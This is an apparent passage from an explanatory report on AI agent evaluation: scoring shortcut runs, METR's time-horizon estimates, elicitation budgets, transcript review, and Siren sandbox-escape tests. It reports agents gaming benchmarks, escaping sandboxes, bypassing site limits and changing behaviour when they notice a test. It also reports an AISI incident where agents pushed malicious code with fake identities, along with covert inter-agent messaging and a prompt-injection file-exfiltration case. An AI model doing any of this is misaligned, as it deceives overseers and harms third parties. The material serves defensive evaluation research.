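METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers some support for monitoring as a limit. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This support is weaker than it looks, because a case in which the agent did erase the evidence would be much less likely to be listed. Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on what it finds. A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages in the package service more than a month before the service failed.

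Kirgis and colleagues answer the argument that "a win is a win" by pointing out that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the harness or the environment. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the Cybench lookups, but a weaker reason to dismiss the CVE-Bench runs, because overwhelming a server doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the test and would work on other servers that lack protection against it. A table of cheating rates doesn't distinguish between these two shortcuts. To judge what they show about an agent's abilities, an evaluator has to ask what each one relied on and whether a deployed agent would have it too.

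### One hundred runs and three scores

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times. The agent succeeds by the intended method in 40 runs, takes a shortcut to the right answer in 10 and fails in 50. The evaluator can count the shortcuts as failures, count them as successes or exclude those runs.

| Treatment of the 10 shortcuts | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fail them | 40/100 = 40% | How often did the agent succeed by the planned route when a shortcut was available? |
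| Count them | 50/100 = 50% | How often did the agent reach the goal by any route in this environment? |
| Exclude them | 40/90 ≈ 44% | How often did the agent succeed in runs where it took no shortcut? |

An evaluator who cares about skill usually wants to know something else, which is how often the agent would succeed if the shortcut were closed. Let *q* be the chance that a run which took the shortcut would otherwise have succeeded by the planned route. If the other 90 runs would have gone the same way, the score with the shortcut closed is

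(40 + 10*q*) / 100

Scoring the shortcut runs as failures gives this figure only if *q* = 0, and scoring them as successes gives it only if *q* = 1. Excluding them amounts to assuming that *q* = 4/9, the success rate of the other 90 runs.

A shortcut run doesn't reveal *q*, because it ends before the agent has shown whether it could have finished without the shortcut. Other evidence suggests that *q* varies a great deal. Opus 4.6 solved eight of 11 BrowseComp problems once Anthropic had blocked the leaked answers, which puts *q* at about 0.73, and Jain's coding results imply a similar value for Opus 4.8. With *q* = 0.75, the score in the example would be 47.5%, so counting shortcut runs as failures would understate the agent's skill by more than counting them as successes would overstate it. But o3 never won a normal game of chess against Stockfish, so *q* was close to zero in that test,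 and counting shortcut runs as failures gave a score that was about right.

The assumption about the other 90 runs may be wrong too. In some of the 50 failures, the agent could have given up on the problem to look for a shortcut, as Opus 4.6 did four times on BrowseComp. If the agent would have succeeded in some of those runs by persisting, its skill could be above 50%.

Another drawback of excluding runs with shortcuts is that it makes the test easier when agents take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks. Say that half of the 100 runs are on easy tasks, with 35 planned successes and 15 failures, and half are on hard ones, with 5 planned successes, 10 shortcuts and 35 failures. Without the shortcuts, the agent's success rate is 70% on easy tasks and 12.5% on hard ones, which averages to about 41% if each half has equal weight. Pooling the remaining 90 runs gives 44%, because easy tasks now make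 up 50 of the 90 runs instead of half.

The choice of rule can also change which agent looks better. A second agent with 45 planned successes, 55 failures and no shortcuts scores 45% under every rule. It beats the first agent if shortcuts count as failures, narrowly beats it if they are excluded, and loses if they count as successes. NIST objects to leaving such loopholes open because they penalise models that keep to the intent of their instructions. Counting shortcuts as failures removes that penalty but can penalise agents that take shortcuts. If *q* is 0.75, the first agent is more skilled than the second but scores five points lower under that rule.

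### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had to make this choice for a real model, and the consequences were much larger than in the example. METR measures agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Before fitting the curve, it uses language models and keywords to search the runs for reward hacking, and several people review whatever the search flags.

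METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally marks such runs as failures, but it also published the results of scoring them in other ways.

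| Treatment of shortcuts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fail them (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart partly because, in METR's curve, each doubling of a task's length reduces the log-odds of success by the same amount. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If counting shortcuts as successes raises the second figure to 65%, the curve is flatter and doesn't reach 50% until about 150 hours. A 20-point increase on the long tasks therefore multiplies the 50% horizon by about 13, to a length far beyond any task the agent attempted.

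The figure of 270 hours shows that the shortcuts were common enough, and on long enough tasks, to change the result drastically. It doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol could do seven weeks of a person's work, even with shortcuts, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Excluding the shortcuts didn't produce a reliable figure either, because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

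METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks. This is sensible because that evidence doesn't depend on how METR treats shortcuts in its own tasks, although the other benchmarks may have had shortcuts too. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. If so, the gap between 11 and 270 hours depends on the test as well as the model, and a differently worded test might have produced a much smaller gap.

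The problem has persisted. The title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### More time and better tools

Far more studies have measured a different gap, between what agents do with a basic set-up and what they do with a better one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed early examples, such as training a finished model to use a web browser. It compared them by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have, even though training a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The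 figures come from other people's results on much older models, but they showed that a model's score could rise a long way after its developer had finished training it.

Recent work has focused on how long agents are allowed to run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests of agents with increasingly large token budgets. On software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. About 8% of the narrow security tasks required budgets of at least 10 million tokens. In one larger exercise, no model could break into a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to breach until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

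Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on security tasks about two hours long when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks 14 hours long when given 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed budget also makes progress look slower than it is. AISI's trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

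These gains don't appear on every test. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a score may also stop rising because the evaluator capped the number of turns or the running time, so a flat curve doesn't always mean the model has reached its limit.

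Other gaps come from faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples, including a security test on which researchers raised scores by 10% just by installing missing software packages. They also studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles bookings for a simulated customer, and measured how reliably 13 models could solve the same task five times in a row. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks, but 25 of the tasks had faults, such as an answer key that broke the airline's written policy. Without those 25, the average rose to 40.0%.

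The score nearly doubled because the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks, on which agents scored almost nothing. Those tasks must have averaged only 1.6% for the average over all 50 to be 20.8%. The researchers had begun their search for faults with tasks that agents nearly always failed. The original score was misleading, but the correction doesn't show that the agents have any ability beyond the planned route.

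| Change to the test or scoring | Effect | What the gap concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many tokens on software tasks (AISI) | Up about 25% | Elicitation |
| Twenty times as many tokens on security tasks (AISI) | 80% horizon from about 2 to 14 hours | Elicitation |
| Missing packages installed (Kirgis and colleagues) | Up 10% | Elicitation |
| Better harness on SWE-bench (Kirgis and colleagues) | Up as much as 20% | Elicitation |
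| Scoring bug in a set of software tasks (Kirgis and colleagues) | Had understated one model's performance by 16% | Grading |
| Faulty tasks removed from τ-Bench (Kirgis and colleagues) | From 20.8% to 40.0% | Grading |
| Hugging Face blocked (NIST, on Scale AI) | Down about 15% | Shortcuts |
| Shortcuts counted for GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | 50% horizon from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Shortcuts |

In the first four rows, the evaluators had not given the agent enough time or a good enough set-up to do its best. None of the gains in these rows required anyone to find a new use for a tool. An agent that solves a 14-hour security task with 50 million tokens may be doing what the evaluator expected, only for longer. These studies are therefore not evidence that tests miss unplanned uses.

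Better elicitation wouldn't necessarily reveal unintended uses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's definition of elicitation, which includes "connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". This means performance on a capability the company already tracks, so a company could do this thoroughly for every capability it tracks and still learn nothing about the others.

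But the two gaps are hard to separate, because a longer run also gives an agent more time to find a shortcut. Some of the extra successes at large budgets could be shortcuts, so the gain in skill could be smaller than it appears. An evaluator can separate the two gaps only by checking how the agent achieved those extra successes. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes how the evaluators elicited those capabilities. The same is true of a claim that omits how the evaluators treated shortcuts.

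### How far "systematically" is justified

AISI writes that tests with fixed budgets "can systematically underestimate" what the best agents can do. This is well supported for long software and security tasks. The tests mostly err by underestimating, and the error is larger for longer tasks and newer models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, had already reached a similar conclusion about recent models and security tests. The HealthBench result shows that the evidence does not extend to every subject.

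But the budget causes that error, and an evaluator can correct it without allowing any unplanned uses. Restricting a test to the planned route is the right way to measure skill. It makes the score too low only if the evaluator fails shortcut runs in which the agent could have succeeded without the shortcut. In the example of 100 runs, that lowers the score by at most 10 points, as long as the shortcut doesn't affect the other runs. If the evaluator misses the shortcuts and counts those runs as successes, the score is too high by up to the same amount. A test can easily have both a tight budget and an undetected shortcut. The errors then partly cancel, and nobody can tell from the score alone which is larger.

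Tests of intended uses systematically underestimate reach in a narrower sense. Within the test environment, a planned-route score can't be too high, and it will be too low whenever the agent has a working shortcut. That follows from the arithmetic and would be true even if shortcuts were extremely rare, so it doesn't show how large the error is. The measured sizes range from a fraction of a percent of runs at CAISI to a more than twentyfold change in GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon. These measurements all involve shortcuts to goals that evaluators had set. No comparable figure exists for outcomes that weren't part of any task, such as the message board, and no study supports an average correction that an evaluator could add to a score.

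A score used to predict an agent's reach in deployment can be too low or too high, depending on what changes after the test. In the calendar example, a score from testing one assistant alone will be too low once the company connects the second. The score will be too high if the company tests both assistants with free-text titles, counts questions they settle by leaving each other messages in those titles, and then replaces the titles with a fixed menu before deployment.

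## How can an evaluation find uses that nobody planned?

A company that scores its calendar assistants only on their bookings won't learn that they can also use the calendar to exchange messages. An evaluator could discover this before running the assistants, by listing what the calendar lets them do, or afterwards, by reading the records of the runs. The evaluator could also set up an opportunity for an unplanned use and see whether the assistants take it. Each method misses some uses that another can find.

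### Listing functions instead of tools

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved web domains. One of these is Anthropic's own, because the product has to call the company's model there, but that domain also accepted file uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an outside report showing that hidden instructions in a document could get Claude to send a user's files to a stranger's account. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

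This was misuse, since a person thought of it, but the same kind of oversight makes repurposing possible. Anthropic had treated its list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each approved domain as a "capability grant" that covers every function an agent can reach there. The company fixed the problem by keeping the domain on the list but allowing only requests belonging to the user's own session.

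An evaluator can describe any tool this way. The entry for a package service would list everything an agent can do through it, including storing a file, and everyone who can read what the agent stores, instead of just "installs software". The evaluator can then ask the same general questions about this list as about a set of planning rules.

The work grows quickly because functions can combine. Five tools make only 10 pairs, but if each tool has four functions, the 20 functions make 190 pairs. The list also shows only what is possible, so it doesn't help an evaluator judge which pairs an agent is likely to use.

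Any list of tool functions will be incomplete. Anthropic warns that a remote tool can change at any time after a company has approved it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude used link-shortening services, which exist to make web addresses easier to share, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Someone listing only the fetching tool's functions would probably have left out link shortening, because it is a function of websites that the tool can reach.

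### Reading the records

A run's transcript records the agent's messages, its requests to tools and the results. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a system, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), in which language models review them. Each reviewer receives a transcript, the task's score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric that lists the known types of cheating for that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For every type it detects, the reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the confidence ratings of several reviewers and reports cases that average at least 5.

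Two parts of the rubric help find uses that nobody planned. A category called "other" collects cheating that fits none of the known types, and an "unintended solution" flag marks cases where cheating led directly to success. The flag doesn't cover failed attempts, such as the wrong guesses that models made on Cybench. The "other" category only works if a reviewer recognises something as cheating, and a reviewer might not see the calendar assistants' messages that way, because the assistants went on to book the right day.

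Averaging reviewers' scores can also hide a discovery. If three reviewers give a case 9, 3 and 2, the average is 4.7 and the case falls below the threshold, although one reviewer was nearly certain. Averaging is sensible for estimating how often known cheating occurs, since it removes one reviewer's false alarms. But when a use is unfamiliar, one reviewer might notice something that the others overlook, so an evaluator looking for new uses should also read cases with a single high score.

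CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers and having people check what they flag. One simple criterion is to flag every successful solution that differs from the expected one. This works even if nobody thought of the shortcut beforehand. It is less useful for open-ended tasks with many good solutions, and it can't detect an outcome unrelated to the task.

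A review can also miss incidents because the evaluators leave out relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

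Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that no similar incident remains in the 481 million transcripts. But the first scan would have missed any unintended use that left no sign of internet access, such as a note in an internal calendar.

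Transcripts can also reveal faults in the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated review of recent tests, which found that models had used several mistakes in how their sandboxes were set up. None of these led to outside systems being compromised. The company also built a classifier that runs during tests. If a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

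### Rules and results for each route

CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI was running it with access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setup to use. CAISI therefore recommends that each benchmark state which forms of access an agent should have and which rules its instructions should contain.

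The rules need careful wording. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up more information about the flaw they were supposed to exploit. But human researchers often download a program's source code to study it, and CAISI considered that reasonable. It rewrote the rules to allow the source code but forbid published analyses of the flaw, and to warn agents that an attempt fails if they cause the required effect without using the flaw. The more accurate rules also reduced false alarms in the transcript review.

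CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In security tests, agents may still install software packages and visit approved sites. This exception is practical because installing packages was the most common use of the internet in CAISI's tests, but it should have its own function list.

A rule against a shortcut may also stop agents from revealing that the shortcut works. Evaluators should state and enforce the rule when they want to measure skill, but to find unplanned uses they need some runs without it, in an environment where the agents' actions can't affect anyone.

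The results of both kinds of run are easier to interpret if the evaluator reports separate counts of planned successes, successful shortcuts, failed shortcuts and ordinary failures, along with any outcomes that were not part of the task. Readers can then calculate the score that suits their question. CAISI also encourages evaluators to share transcripts. SWE-bench hosts records of the runs submitted to its public ranking, which allowed outsiders to check how much the leak in the version history had affected the ranking.

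### Planting an opportunity

Testing an agent directly can show how it would respond to a particular opening, which listing functions and reading transcripts do not. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren, an evaluation from Anthropic, gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful outside it, such as a file or a password, and nobody tells the agent that it may leave.

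*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren combines 26 weakened sandboxes with various tasks and added pressures to make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Six Claude models were tested on the same scenarios without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* adds that some tasks are impossible to finish inside the sandbox, so Siren includes blocked routes, which made shortcuts more common in other experiments.

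*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes three things that Siren measures: whether the agent reaches or tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether it does so without any reasonable justification. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. The four newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate was 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

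The researchers also changed parts of the scenarios and added protective measures.

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | At most 6 points |
| Remove text giving the model broad authority over its machine, or telling it to search thoroughly and report what it checked | Down 23 to 26 points in five of six models |
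| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its boundary | Down by 68% to 96% of the original rate |
| Provide a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Down 7 to 33 points |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check of each action | Down to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

The 96% reduction is relative, so it would lower a rate of 25% to 1%. One of the six rules tells the agent to stop and say so when it needs something it was not given. Like the reporting tool, this rule gives the agent an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished, which also reduced shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. The small effect of deadlines is also consistent with that experiment. The effect of telling a model to search thoroughly is a bigger problem for evaluators, because this is an ordinary instruction and could easily appear in a prompt meant to bring out an agent's best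 performance.

Anthropic has added examples of respecting boundaries to its training. In a WIRED interview quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), O'Rahilly says this could be a major reason for the improvement. Models trained on such examples might have learned to behave well only in scenarios like Siren's, though a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios is some evidence against this. Faisal reports that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of those scenarios, while three newer models did so in 3.1% to 5.1%. But both evaluations test whether models escape sandboxes, so neither shows how the newer models treat a shared calendar.

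The main limitation of planted opportunities is that they only include openings someone thought to plant. Siren can show how often agents notice and use known types of openings, and which instructions change that rate. An evaluator can't use the rate to estimate how many unknown openings a company's own systems contain. Anthropic also warns that the rates don't represent how often agents leave their sandboxes in real use.

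### When the model notices the test

A capable model may take a password left just outside a faulty sandbox as a sign of a test, and may then behave differently. It isn't obvious whether this makes the measured rates too high or too low. O'Rahilly told WIRED that, in other experiments, Claude behaved more responsibly when it thought a scenario was real. If that holds for Siren, its rates are too high.

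An earlier model gave the opposite result. Anthropic's researchers found internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became active when a scenario seemed artificial. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. A test the model recognised would then make it look safer than it was. The experiments used different models and scenarios, so both results may be right, and an evaluator can't correct for the problem by adjusting every score in the same direction.

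Hiding an evaluation from the agent is difficult. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI placed an agent in a sandbox and took some measures to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### The cost of real internet access

An evaluator can avoid artificial services by giving agents the real internet. AISI did this in the July 2026 security evaluation in which Mythos 5 took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Seven models made 122 attempts at tasks such as finding protected data on two simulated networks. The agents had internet access to download the tools they needed, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour to measure the models' full abilities.

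In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but said that in several cases human vigilance had prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped.

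In the report, the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions came from two models. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates are less precise than they look, because agents that found leftovers from an earlier run were not acting independently of it.

AISI had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made agents believe the task had no permitted solution, although agents took similar actions in some runs without the mistake. The actions took place from 25 July until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

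Outside experts drew different lessons from the incident. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She thinks talk of agents going rogue can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour has appeared in several developers' models despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it. On either view, evaluators shouldn't rely on a model's restraint when that restraint is what they are testing.

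AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time and is adding finer controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

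These restrictions protect other people, but they also shrink the reachable set *R*. Testing an agent without internet access can't show what it would do with a website's forms or messages. Simulated services can restore some of those functions. Siren's scenarios include an imitation of an internet service. The weakened sandbox sits inside a second one that is cut off from the outside world, in case an agent finds an opening that the researchers hadn't intended.

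A substitute can reveal more if it copies the original more closely. An agent can read saved web pages but can't post to them. An imitation website can accept posts and return invented replies, but it has only the functions that its programmers included. Bird and Layzell made the same objection to simulating circuits. A private copy of the real software, filled with invented people and records, keeps functions that nobody thought about. This is the best choice for a calendar, but nobody can make a private copy of the whole web.

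### What the EU code asks for

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, developers should reduce the risk of underestimating a model by adjusting factors such as its computing time, harness, tools and prompts, and by training it further. These efforts should at least match what a relevant malicious user could manage. They should also match the model's expected use, including the harness and tools it would have in a product.

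Testing an assistant with the same tools it will have in use would prevent one of the simplest errors, such as leaving out its calendar. But better elicitation alone may not reveal unintended uses. The code's provision for open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviour and emergent properties addresses this problem more directly. Developers choose the method, however, so two companies could both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

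### A test plan for the two assistants

Suppose the company with the sales and purchasing assistants wants to test them before connecting both to its calendar. Its evaluator first writes down the intended uses, which are to find free slots and to book, move and cancel meetings. The evaluator then lists the calendar's functions, which include emailing the title of each new event to everyone who follows the calendar.

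| Function | Intended use | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Write an event title | Describe a meeting | Leave text for another reader |
| Choose a start time | Schedule a meeting | Send a few bits to a reader who knows the code |
| Read events | Find free slots | Read text that another assistant left |
| Email new titles to followers | Announce meetings | Send text to people, including any customers who follow the calendar |

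The company had not considered the last row, and it can remove customers from the email list before running anything. For the other rows, the evaluator sets up a private copy of the calendar software with invented staff and orders, and sends the copy's emails to a dummy mailbox. The evaluator resets the copy before each run so that no assistant finds notes from another run.

The sales assistant has to book a meeting for the day an order arrives and include a six-digit delivery reference in its report. The evaluator tests four versions, with 300 runs of each:

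- **Open:** sales has the date and reference in its own records.
- **Blocked:** only purchasing has them.
- **Blocked, with help:** only purchasing has them, but sales can ask a member of staff.
- **Blocked, with a hint:** only purchasing has them, and the prompt mentions that titles can hold any text.

In the blocked versions, the evaluator changes the reference at random for every run. If sales reports the right one without asking anybody, the information must have come from purchasing somehow. The chance of guessing it is one in a million, so this check detects a successful exchange through any channel, including one that isn't in the table. A program also compares the calendar and mailbox before and after each run and lists every change. Model reviewers are given the intended uses and flag changes that those uses don't explain. People then read everything that any reviewer flagged with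 high confidence, and a random sample of the rest.

Invented results might look like this.

| Outcome | Open | Blocked | With help | With a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right booking by an intended route | 276 | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Right booking after a message between assistants | 0 | 15 | 3 | 210 |
| Tried to send a message, but failed | 0 | 24 | 3 | 30 |
| Reported that the date was missing | 6 | 171 | 24 | 39 |
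| Other failure | 18 | 90 | 15 | 21 |
| **Total** | **300** | **300** | **300** | **300** |

An ordinary evaluation would have included only the open version, and so would have shown a score of 92% and no messages. Even 300 runs without a message leave a rate of up to 1% plausible under the same conditions. In the blocked version, the assistants tried to exchange messages in 39 runs, or 13%, and succeeded in 5%. If the company expects 40 such requests a day, about two would lead to a successful exchange.

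With the hint, the assistants tried to send messages in 240 runs, or 80%. Most of the difference is probably because the hint gave them the idea, although they may also have taken it as permission. If they are no more willing to send messages without the hint than with it, they must have thought of it in at least 13/80, or about 16%, of the blocked runs.

Letting the assistants ask a member of staff cut the attempts from 39 to 6 and produced 255 correct bookings, so the company would do well to allow this. If it also wants to prevent messages in titles, it can replace free-text titles with a menu and repeat the blocked version. The evaluator should include some runs that give both assistants a code for start times, to confirm that they can still communicate that way, and some without the code, to see whether they ever invent one.

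The company should review the function list again whenever it changes the model or connects something new. For example, if it later lets customers book their own meetings, strangers will be able to write meeting titles that both assistants read. None of these 1,200 runs tested how the assistants respond to titles written by strangers.
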